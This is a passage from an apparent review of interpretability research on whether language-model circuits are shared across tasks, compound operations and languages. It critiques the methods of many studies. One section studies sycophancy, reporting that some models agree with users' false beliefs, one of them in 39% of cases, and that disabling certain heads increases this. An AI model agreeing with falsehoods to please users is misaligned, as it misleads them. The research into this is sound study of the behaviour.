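Tests of the first criterion covered all twelve models, but tests of the others covered fewer. Individual heads, for example, were patched in only three models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The second criterion holds better for the heads as a group than for each head. In six models, the average cosine between a top head's outputs on the two tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, but in several of them, a few heads' outputs on the two tasks pointed in somewhat opposite directions.

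Pandey also repeated the analysis with a second set of trivia questions to measure the overlap within a single task. In Llama-3.3-70B, the two question sets shared 61 of their top 72 heads for sycophancy and 57 for evaluating statements. Sycophancy and evaluation shared 51. Changing the task altered the top heads only a little more than changing the questions did. The ten-task study has no same-task baseline for its median IoU of 0.11.

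The two tasks seem to share mainly the judgment of whether something is correct. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the true-or-false task with another that required this judgment left the overlap with sycophancy at 13 of 15 heads. Removing the judgment reduced it to five. When models were instructed to lie, the overlap with sycophancy was usually lower than for evaluating statements, and in Gemma-2-2B it was six of 15. At least by this measure, agreeing with a falsehood is more similar to recognizing one than to deliberately telling one.

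Interventions partly support a common mechanism for sycophancy and evaluating statements. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey traced 275 edges and found that their effects on the two tasks were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.993). Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer, gave similar correlations. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B increased sycophancy from 28% to 81%. It also changed the model's answers much more than disabling other heads with equally large output weights, although in Mistral-7B this difference was small.

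However, disabling the same heads left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on evaluating statements at about 70%. If the heads were essential to both tasks, accuracy should have fallen. The model may have other ways to evaluate a statement, or the heads may use the outcome of a judgment that the model makes elsewhere. In either case, the model needs these heads to resist a mistaken user but not to recognize a false statement. (Accuracy also held steady in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50% to begin with, no better than guessing.)

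The overlap also doesn't indicate how often a model is sycophantic. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but different later training, did so only 3.5% of the time. The number of shared top heads fell only slightly, from 57 to 51 of 72.

### Similar instructions with different neurons

The opposite pattern appears among tasks that look very similar. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six instructions about the form of a response, such as avoiding commas, adding a title or writing entirely in capitals. They compared pretrained Llama models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained to follow requests.

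Their method copies weights instead of activations:

1. In the tuned model, find the direction in the residual stream that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it.
2. Copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the pretrained model.
3. Run the modified model on a prompt with the instruction and measure how much closer its activation comes to that direction.

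If the activation moves much closer, tuning probably stored part of the ability in that head or neuron. Testing neurons one by one would take too long, so the researchers first screened them with a gradient-based estimate similar to attribution patching.

The top heads and neurons for the six instructions had limited overlap. To see whether this affected behavior, Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six. Copying usually helped most on the instruction the neurons came from, with some improvement on others.

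Yet the circuits for the different instructions carried out a similar sequence of steps. Early neurons responded to the instruction, heads in the middle layers gathered this information and passed it on, and later neurons turned it into the required text. The tasks therefore seem to share an algorithm but only some of their components, although this description is general enough to fit many other tasks.

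The method also makes some kinds of sharing hard to detect. It compares a tuned model with its pretrained version, so a component that tuning barely changed will have almost no measured effect, even if all six tasks depend on it. Each instruction has its own target direction, which favors components specific to that instruction. The researchers studied the six instructions for which they could find a reliable direction, so these may not be typical of instructions.

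### Is it really the ability?

Tasks that require the same ability also tend to have similar prompts and answers, so it is hard to conclude from the arithmetic results that circuits are organized by ability. In the ten-task study, for example, agreement, pronoun gender and negative polarity all require a choice between a few common function words. IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking all require a word that already appears in the prompt. The first group might have similar circuits because of the type of answer, and the second because all three tasks involve copying.

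The Wug test and hypernymy count against the first explanation. The answer to the Wug test is an invented noun from the prompt, sometimes with an ending added, while the answer to hypernymy is an ordinary noun that doesn't appear in the prompt. Both tasks still grouped with the other formal tasks on cross-task faithfulness.

The copying explanation is harder to rule out. Repeating a random token requires copying but not keeping track of a situation, and Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for this task overlapped slightly more with those for IOI, Colored Objects, entity tracking and hypernymy than with those for the other tasks. This suggests that copying accounts for part of the 0.27 overlap among the three situation tasks, although the difference was small and copying can't explain the overlap with hypernymy. A better test would use the same situations but require answers that don't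 appear in the prompt.

Similar wording could also explain the overlap. It probably contributes to the IoU of 0.43 between the two capital tasks, which are nearly two versions of one task. It is less of a concern for the sycophancy result, because the prompts for the two tasks are worded differently. (Pandey calls the templates identical at one point, but the prompts listed in the paper differ.) However, both tasks present a proposed answer and ask for a verdict. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared 41 of its top 100 sparse features with evaluating statements and 24 with judging whether a movie review is positive. Some of the sharing therefore seems to come from giving any kind of verdict.

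In the arithmetic study, the sentence-parsing task is an awkward case for a division into language and arithmetic:

| Circuit, tested on sentence parsing | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

A circuit for rewriting arithmetic (the spelling-out task) does far better at parsing sentences than a circuit for grammar does, so whatever sentence parsing and spelling out share doesn't match the labels "linguistic" and "arithmetic". The layout of the prompt isn't enough to explain the transfer either. Sentence parsing, spelling out and expression parsing all begin with an instruction followed by material to work on, and their answers all depend on picking out part of that material, yet the expression-parsing circuit did badly on the other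 two tasks in Qwen3-8B (0.14 and 0.05).

Circuit size can also create apparent similarities. In the ten-task study, two of the largest circuits, for hypernymy and Colored Objects, performed best on other tasks. The entity-tracking circuit was also large but transferred poorly, so size doesn't fully explain transfer. Kisako and colleagues could check this more directly because they used both fixed and variable sizes. Arithmetic and grammar remained separate under all three definitions. But when each circuit was only as large as its own task required, the rewriting circuits did worse on other tasks, including arithmetic. At least part of the transfer from rewriting to computing therefore came from edges that rewriting didn't need.

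Scoring only the first token of an answer can also make tasks look more alike. For expression parsing, the full answer might be "2 * 5", but the main experiments checked only whether the model gave "2" a higher probability than the first token of the wrong answer. The agreement, pronoun and hypernymy circuits scored a suspiciously high 0.31 to 0.35 on this task in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers scored the complete answers, these circuits did worse, which widened the gap between expression parsing and the linguistic tasks. The scores for computing in words hardly changed. The search for circuits still used only the first token, so the circuits could lack components needed only for the rest of the answer.

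## Are circuits for compound tasks built from the circuits of their parts?

Some tasks consist of smaller tasks. To turn "bogus" into "auténtico", for instance, one can find the opposite, "authentic", and then translate it into Spanish. A model that can do both steps might reuse the circuit for each, or it might have a separate circuit that maps "bogus" directly to "auténtico".

Suppose task C consists of task A followed by task B. If the model builds C from its parts, the following should hold:

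1. C's circuit contains most of the circuits for A and B, plus something that passes A's result on to B.
2. Removing A's part ruins A and C but leaves B mostly intact.
3. Combining the circuits for A and B gives a circuit that can do at least some of C.

In practice, performance on B will also drop a little, because A and B probably share general-purpose parts such as mover heads. The test is whether performance on A drops much more.

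### Early tests with learned masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether networks reuse the same weights when a task requires the same operation twice. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that turned each weight on or off. They trained the mask so that the remaining weights performed one chosen part of the task, and they penalized keeping weights on so that the mask would drop any that weren't needed for that part.

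In one experiment, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The network learned addition twice, and the masks identifying the weights for each sum had little in common, even though the same weights could have been used for both. Removing the weights for a + b from a simple feedforward network cut accuracy on that sum to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%.

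Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the obstacle, because a network can reuse its addition weights only if it learns to bring both pairs of numbers to them in the same format. Transformers have an advantage here, since they apply the same weights at every position in the text. But the researchers also tested a transformer that had learned to carry out all kinds of commands, such as turning "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained a mask on a subset of the commands in which "jump" never appeared in combinations, although other verbs did. The weights that the mask kept did much worse on combinations with "jump", so the model apparently didn't rely only on a general rule for "twice".

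That inference is weaker than the one from addition. The penalty removes any weight that isn't needed to fit the reduced data, which could include a connection between "jump" and a perfectly general rule.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network handles each part of a compound task in its own subnetwork, one that can be removed without much harm to the other part. They call such a network structurally compositional. In one task, a network saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was inside another *and* touching it. The researchers learned one mask to isolate a subnetwork for "inside" and another for "touching". They then tested each subnetwork, and the network without it, on cases that depended on only one of the two properties.

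Many networks passed both tests at least partly. The tests of BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, included sentences whose subject and verb both had to be singular. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the vision models. There were clear exceptions, such as an image network that had to judge number and contact. Contact had a small subnetwork of its own, but number was spread out, and the result for number was no different from that of a randomly initialized network.

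The two studies are compatible because a network can keep different operations apart and still fail to reuse one operation in two places. Lepori and colleagues' tasks also require two conditions to hold at once, so neither part needs the other's result. When B depends on A, the network must also pass A's result to B.

### Ten string edits in one model

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared circuits for ten closely related operations on strings of symbols. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer from scratch, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Six of the operations change a single string:

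| Instruction | Output for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four join two strings in either order or delete one of them. The model got at least 94% of the single-string prompts right for each instruction and 83% to nearly 100% of the others.

To find the circuits, Mondorf and colleagues used continuous sparsification, which Lepori and colleagues had applied to weights. Here it applies to individual neurons in the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules. Each neuron gets a learned number *s*, and the method replaces its activation with a mixture:

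mixed activation = σ(βs) · actual activation + (1 − σ(βs)) · average activation

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts every *s* to minimize

difference from the full model's predictions + λ · sum of all σ(βs)

The second term keeps the circuit small, and λ sets how much size matters relative to accuracy. β rises during training, which pushes each σ(βs) toward 0 or 1, so by the end every neuron is either in the circuit or fixed at its average. Unlike EAP-IG, this method selects all the neurons together, so it can account for how they interact.

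The researchers checked the method on small transformers whose circuits they already knew, because they had compiled the models from written programs with a tool called Tracr. The method recovered those circuits. (Wei and colleagues, whose work on speech is discussed below, say the whole study was limited to compiled models, but these served only as a check.) Five searches for one circuit with different random seeds gave identical results, an IoU of 1.0, which rules out random variation in the search as an explanation for differences between tasks. However, replacing neurons' values with zero instead of their average led to noticeably different circuits.

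Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, which makes sense because all three move symbols around. But these circuits did poorly on each other's tasks. The swap circuit got 27% of reverse prompts right, and the reverse circuit got 1% of swap prompts right. The circuit for putting the second of two strings first did well on all four two-string tasks, but it was the largest circuit, with 39% of the neurons.

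### Is copying a part of echoing?

Echo is the simplest case for the hypothesis. Given "echo A B C D", the model has to do what it does for "copy A B C D" and then write another D. The echo circuit should therefore contain the copy circuit, plus something that produces the extra D. The repeat circuit should also contain the copy circuit, plus something that returns to the start of the string.

The accuracy of each circuit on the other tasks fits this:

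| Circuit | On copy | On echo | On repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% |

The copy circuit can't perform echo or repeat, as expected if it were part of the larger circuits. It is the smallest of the ten circuits, and Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in the others. Most of what remains of it in the decoder is cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder, so it seems to carry symbols from the encoder to the decoder.

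A good part of the copy circuit could lie outside the repeat circuit, even though it is described as "largely embedded" there. The copy circuit has about 13% of the neurons and the repeat circuit about 20%, so full containment would give an IoU of about 0.67. An IoU of 0.30, the top of the range for most pairs, would mean that 58% of the copy circuit's neurons were also in the repeat circuit, compared with 20% by chance.

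The echo circuit might instead score high on copy because it includes some general machinery for following instructions, which would let it do an easy task like copying even if echoing didn't involve the copy circuit. It must still respond to the instruction, since it stops in the right place when the instruction is "copy". A better test would be to remove the copy neurons from the echo circuit and check whether it could still produce the extra D.

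### What happens when two circuits are combined?

Mondorf and colleagues also formed unions of circuits, keeping every neuron that belonged to either one and fixing the rest at their averages for the first circuit's task. Some unions could do tasks that neither circuit could do well alone:

| Circuits combined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
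| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The 78% for echo is impressive, but it isn't composition in the sense of doing one operation and then another. Repeating A B C D and then reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D. A union of circuits also doesn't specify which operation comes first. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activations of the first toward a state in which the model can do another of its tasks.

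I think a simpler account is at least as likely. The full model can do all ten tasks, and a union of two circuits restores more of it than either circuit alone. If the repeat and reverse circuits happen to cover most of what echo needs, their union will do echo. Size alone can't explain the results, since adding the swap circuit to the repeat circuit destroyed its ability to repeat. Still, adding the same number of random neurons would be a useful control.

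The study also doesn't include circuits for prompts that combine different operations, such as "echo reverse A B C D". The model learned to handle such prompts, but the data used to find each circuit contained only one kind of operation, sometimes applied more than once. The result is good evidence that related operations share neurons, but weaker evidence that the model chains its circuits. Li and Subramani's objection that unrelated tasks also share components applies less here, because it concerns heads and whole MLP blocks, while these circuits consist of neurons.

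### Building a syllable classifier from phoneme circuits

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, combined many more circuits. They pruned HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, into 39 circuits, each of which detects whether a syllable contains a particular vowel or consonant. They wanted to identify whole syllables by merging these circuits.

Plain unions worked badly, partly because some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit dominated the union. The circuits also interfered with each other, because a weight that helps detect one sound can hurt the detection of another. Wei and colleagues rescaled the masks to address the imbalance. To limit interference, they considered one weight matrix or set of connections at a time and merged the masks there only if every circuit's score stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

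The researchers merged the circuits in pairs, then merged the pairs into groups of four, and so on. If a group of four couldn't share a mask, the pairs inside it kept whatever they had already shared. On the 15 vowels, this gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for unmerged circuits and 77.9% when they added one vowel at a time.

For syllables, a separate circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first. The merged vowel and consonant circuits then each identify a sound, and the program puts the two in order. This pipeline identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the circuits were unmerged. In 99.5% of the matrices, at least some of the phonemes shared a mask, and in 30.3% all of them did.

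These percentages don't measure how similar the original circuits were, because the algorithm creates the sharing wherever accuracy allows it. The researchers also designed the steps that turn phonemes into syllables. CircuitTree therefore shows that dozens of circuits can coexist in one set of weights with little loss of accuracy, which is useful for engineering, but not that HuBERT itself recognizes syllables by combining phoneme circuits.

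Wei and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that the union of two GPT-2 circuits for different tasks largely preserved performance on both. Neither task was a step in the other, so this again tests only whether circuits can coexist.

### Transferring an ability between related tasks

If two tasks use the same circuit, training that improves it on one task should also help on the other. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found such an effect for input length in small transformers, with six layers of six heads, trained on a main task with short inputs and a related task with longer ones.

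Models trained only on additions of up to 16 digits failed on longer numbers. When the training also included subtractions of up to 32 digits, the best models could add numbers well beyond 16 digits. Replacing subtraction with copying the first number, an unrelated task of the same length, didn't help, so training on long inputs alone wasn't enough.

One of their tasks is a real compound, in which the model has to reverse a string and switch the case of every letter. Training on longer examples of both parts let the model do the compound task on longer strings. Training on only one part helped less, and training on reversal helped more than training on case switching. This fits the hypothesis well, since keeping track of positions is presumably the harder part of the compound task.

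To look for shared parts, Cai and colleagues mean-ablated each head and recorded how much accuracy fell, which gave a map of 36 values for each task. They compared two tasks by averaging the absolute differences between corresponding values in their maps, and repeated this at many points during training. They also calculated a generalization gap, the average difference in accuracy between the two tasks over a range of input lengths.

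In most pairs of related tasks, the ablation maps became more similar when the gap narrowed and less similar when it widened. For arithmetic, the similarity of the heads' attention patterns also changed with the gap. For strings, only the similarity of the ablation maps did, which suggests that two tasks can depend on the same heads even when those heads attend differently. Neither measure changed with the gap when addition was paired with the unrelated copying task.

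The relationship may be partly automatic, because a model that gets a task wrong has little accuracy to lose. Its map for that task will be nearly flat and will differ from the map for a task it can do. As the model improves on the first task, the two maps will tend to look more alike even if different heads matter. The unrelated pair is some evidence against this explanation, but an intervention would be more convincing, such as preventing the two tasks from using the same heads and checking whether the transfer disappears. The transfer also appeared with only some random initializations, even when the data were identical.

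Cai and colleagues got similar transfer when they fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model. Later pretraining checkpoints of this model also performed better on long inputs after fine-tuning. The evidence about heads, however, comes from the models they trained from scratch.

### Multi-step tasks in pretrained language models

The results from small trained models apply only partly to models trained on ordinary text. Mondorf and colleagues trained their model on data in which every operation had its own name and the compound prompts spelled out each step. Ordinary text is rarely this explicit, and it often contains the answer to a two-step question as a single fact.

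In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 two-step tasks, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish and giving the birth year of a film's director. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into scores for the next token, as if the model ended there. If a model does the steps in order, the result of the first step should become prominent in the middle layers before the final answer appears.

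In Llama 3 3B, the intermediate result appeared before the final answer for some tasks but not others. The English opposite appeared before its Spanish translation, but the director's name didn't appear before the year of birth, even on questions that the model answered correctly. In 82% of individual examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none.

The logit lens can miss information in other formats, so the absence of a trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the first step. But a second method and an intervention supported the distinction. In some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to the representation of any input gives the representation of its answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the first step tended to be (r² = 0.65). The model may treat such a task as one operation, even though people would describe it as two.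 If so, the compound task's circuit need not contain the circuits for the two steps.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, report more consistent evidence of separate steps. On 15 two-step tasks, models learned the steps at different depths and carried them out in order through the layers. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Kisako and colleagues found little connection between the circuits for parsing an arithmetic expression and those for computing its value, which is a further reason not to assume that a model's steps match a person's.

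Tracing circuits for factual questions also hints at intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The key neurons for this question included a group related to Dallas and another related to Texas. In GPT-2 Large, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used EAP-IG on 100 two-step questions and found that MLP blocks dominated the first 11 layers, where earlier work locates the recall of single facts. A second cluster of MLP blocks was active around layers 17 to 22 and may combine the facts. Neither result shows that the model would use the same parts for each step alone.

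Even when a model can do both steps, it may fail to connect them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama 3 3B answered each step correctly by itself, it still got the compound question wrong in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that models often retrieve the intermediate result but don't use it in later layers. To do a compound task, a model therefore needs a working connection between the circuits for the steps as well as the circuits themselves.

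The evidence for reuse is stronger for small, general-purpose routines. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies a few heads that track how much of a target length remains. Probing their output suggested that they are involved in many tasks, including predicting where a tweet quoted in a news article will end and laying out plain-text tables.

In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that in GPT-2 small, the skill of looking up the previous token is part of induction, which is part of learning from examples. They searched for whole paths through the model instead of single edges. Their overlap score was 0.74 for induction with the previous-token skill, and 0.63 for learning from examples with induction. Three edge-based methods gave scores below 0.2 for the same pairs.

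The scores are hard to interpret, though. Chen and colleagues describe 0.74 as the share of induction paths that also belong to the previous-token skill, but 74% of the 466 induction paths is about 345, and the previous-token skill has only 325 paths. The score probably counts a long path as shared if it contains a shorter one. Their removal test doesn't separate the skills, because removing the paths for any one skill reduced accuracy on all of them to 8% or less. The researchers had already pruned the model for each prompt until it needed almost everything that was left, and removing 500 random paths also lowered accuracy to between 18% and 30%.

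A compound task may also need a simple routine in one model but not in another, so knowing which parts one model uses is a poor guide to which parts another needs. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated heads that attend to the previous token in three models with about a billion active parameters. Accuracy on IOI fell by 82 percentage points from 90.4% in Pythia 1B, but rose by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE. Ablating induction heads changed accuracy by no more than 3 points in any model, even though they are part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2.

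## Does the same task use the same circuit in different languages?

A language model that can do a task in English and Chinese might use one circuit for both languages or a separate circuit for each. It could also share only part of the circuit, with early components that convert each language into common concepts, shared components that work on those concepts, and late components that produce words in the right language. Translating a prompt is a useful test of reuse because it changes almost every token but keeps the meaning.

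### A shared signal for singular and plural

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. They used English sentence openings like "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which calls for "has", and similar prompts in Spanish. When they patched attention heads, head 13.7 had the largest effect in both languages. In both, head 17.4 also helped the model choose the right verb, and head 17.7 worked against it.

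The outputs of head 13.7 vary most along a direction that clearly separates singular from plural subjects, so the head seems to encode the subject's grammatical number as a position along this direction. Neurons in later MLP blocks respond to this position and promote the matching verbs.

In the most informative experiment, adding the direction found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences switched the model from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. In one example, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced "es" and "era" ("is" and "was") in the top ten predictions, while common words such as "de" and "en" stayed.

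The English direction changed Spanish verbs in the expected way, so the later components must respond to the same signal in both languages. If the two languages shared only head 13.7, and it wrote "plural" in a different direction for each, with different neurons responding, the English direction should have had little effect on Spanish verbs.

The end of the circuit differs more between languages. MLP block 17 contributes much more in Spanish than in English, and one of its neurons promotes plural verbs in several languages but not in English. The experiment also worked less well in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, where the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects.

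### English and Chinese

English and Spanish have similar grammar and many related words. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a more distant pair, English and Chinese. It tests IOI in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model that ranks the right name above the wrong one in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. For each head, the paper records how often its contribution to the residual stream passed a threshold.

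These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task. Changing the task made more difference than changing the language, though 0.48 is still fairly high for two unrelated tasks. Path patching gave stronger evidence, since it found mostly the same heads doing the same steps of the IOI algorithm in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small, trained only on English, with CPM, a model of the same architecture trained only on Chinese. Both models had heads that detect the repeated name, inhibit attention to it and copy the other name. Because the models were trained separately, they share an algorithm but no components.

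One difference the paper describes is that GPT-2 has negative mover heads while CPM has a copy suppression head. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because McDougall and colleagues showed that one of GPT-2's negative mover heads works by copy suppression. But CPM's head lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps, while GPT-2's lowers the score of the right answer.

BLOOM mostly uses the same set of heads for English and Chinese. The single-language models make this result more interesting, because if English and Chinese text each lead to the same algorithm, a multilingual model could easily learn it twice, in two sets of heads.

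The second task required something that only English has. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", an English speaker has to change the verb to "walked", but Chinese verbs have no separate past form, so the model can simply repeat the verb. Zhang and colleagues removed different components from Qwen2-0.5B-instruct and looked at the ranking of possible next tokens:

| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
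|---|---|---|
| Three heads that promote the verb in any form | Past-tense verbs fall by 142 places on average | Verbs fall by 202 places |
| Two heads that favor the past tense | Present-tense verbs rise by 83 places | The right verb rises by 5 places |
| MLP blocks from layer 20 onward | The right verb comes first for 18% of verbs, down from 58% | 24%, down from about 25% |

In both languages, the model needs the heads that supply the verb, but it needs the components that put the verb in the past tense only for English. The Chinese evidence is weak, though, because the model's first choice was right for only about a quarter of the 62 verbs before any intervention. The two past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with "了", a suffix that often marks a completed action, so they may represent something more general than English grammar, even though the Chinese task doesn't require them.

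### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on many more languages, 29 in total. It used six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). In 24 of the languages, the verb changes form to agree with the subject. Verbs in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not, and English verbs do so only after subjects like "he" or "she".

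The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which calls for "speaks". The corrupted prompt had a different pronoun. Gidi and colleagues patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run and measured the effect in two ways:

target-logit recovery = score of the right ending after patching − its score before patching

minimal-pair recovery = (patched lead − corrupted lead) / (clean lead − corrupted lead)

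The "lead" is the score of the right ending minus the score of the ending that the corrupted prompt calls for. For example, the Spanish verb "meter" ("to put in") becomes "metes" after "tú" ("you") and "meto" after "yo" ("I"). With "tú" in the clean prompt and "yo" in the corrupted one, two heads could have these effects (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Score of "-es" | Score of "-o" | Lead of "-es" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
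|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Corrupted | 3 | 8 | −5 | | |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 5 | 6 | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 5 | 10 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

Head A helps the model choose between the endings, while head B raises the logits of both equally. Target-logit recovery doesn't distinguish between the two heads, but minimal-pair recovery counts only head A.

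For each language, the researchers mapped the size of every head's effect, ignoring its sign, and correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. Among the 24 conjugating languages, the average correlation under minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns and the direction of patching. Correlations under target-logit recovery were lower and more variable. A likely reason is that this measure includes heads like B, which affect verb endings in general and may differ more between languages.

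Minimal-pair recovery doesn't work for languages like Swedish, where "talar" ("speak") is correct with every pronoun, so there is no second ending to compare. To include such languages, Gidi and colleagues used target-logit recovery. By this measure, conjugating languages were much more similar to each other than to non-conjugating ones.

English belongs partly to each group. Its map was more similar to those of the conjugating languages when changing the pronoun also changed the verb ("I speak" to "he speaks") than when the verb stayed the same ("I speak" to "you speak"). This held in all six models. The language was the same in both conditions, so the difference can't come from vocabulary, script or the amount of English training data.

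This difference could partly come from noise, however. When both prompts call for the same verb, patching a head has little to restore, and small accidental effects may make up much of the map. Noisy maps correlate poorly with other maps, which would also explain why the non-conjugating languages had low similarity to each other, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are close relatives. Making each map twice with different verbs would show how much of the difference is noise.

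Gidi and colleagues also checked whether the shared heads attend to the same things. For heads in the top 20 for two languages, they split the attention from the last position between the pronoun, the basic form of the verb, and everything else. These profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages under both measures.

That number is less impressive than it looks because "everything else" gets about 69% of the attention in conjugating languages and 76% in non-conjugating ones, which makes almost any two profiles similar. Even the average profiles of these two groups, which are supposed to differ, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Attention to the pronoun is more informative, at 29% in conjugating languages and 18% in the others.

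The study doesn't include an unrelated task for comparison, so it's hard to judge how high a correlation of 0.59 is. It also covers only attention heads, and its prompts explicitly ask for a conjugation, which ordinary sentences don't. Even so, the overlap extends well beyond a few related languages. In a version of BLOOM with saved training checkpoints, the overlap tended to grow during training, so the model doesn't seem to start with a common circuit and then specialize it for each language.

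### Shared features in the middle layers

A model could still use the same heads and MLP blocks for different purposes in two languages, so some studies compare sparse features instead. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language and led to features for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question.

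The researchers tested this by swapping features. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each question. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The circuits weren't identical, though. Of 27 features in their multilingual part, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three circuits.

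To see whether this was typical, the researchers ran the model on paragraphs and their translations. For each pair, they calculated the IoU of the features active on the two texts and compared it with the IoU for unrelated paragraphs. Sharing was highest in the middle layers. It was also greater in larger models, and Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. (Gidi and colleagues found no such consistent increase with model size, but they measured the importance of heads for one task, not the activity of features on general text.)

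Arora and colleagues repeated the opposites experiment with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using nine languages and six words. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt, while only tens encoded the word or the request for an opposite. These counts show that much of a circuit can be devoted to language even on a task with a shared core. They don't show that the language neurons matter most, because a few neurons can have most of the effect on the output.

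Models can develop a shared core even when English does not dominate their training data, which suggests that the core does not depend on converting everything into English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of languages. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all of them). In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the text, and it also appeared in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

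So English isn't necessary for languages to share middle layers, although other languages' features overlapped more with those of English as its share of the training data rose. The sharing of middle layers was absent in models with only four layers, which may be too shallow for separate stages.

Harrasse and colleagues also found a few late features active on most tokens of one language. Removing those for one language and adding those for another made words in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. This result fits the idea that languages share the middle layers and differ in the early and late ones, as does the Spanish circuit in Gemma, which differed from the English one in the late MLP blocks.

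### How much is specific to one language?

The studies of agreement and past tense suggest that two languages share components when a task requires the same operation in both. If that fully explained the sharing, circuits for a task that is the same in every language should differ little between languages.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Bridge Routing Heads*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B two-step questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, such as what the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country is. They looked for heads that carry the intermediate answer ("Australia") to the end of the prompt, and found one pool of heads for all five languages plus a separate pool for each language. The separate pools barely overlapped, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen.

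The low overlap is partly due to the method. Kim and colleagues first excluded the heads that ranked highly in all five languages, which were the most likely to be shared. They then took the top 4% of the remaining heads for each language. Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.02, so the result for Llama is close to chance and the one for Qwen is above it.

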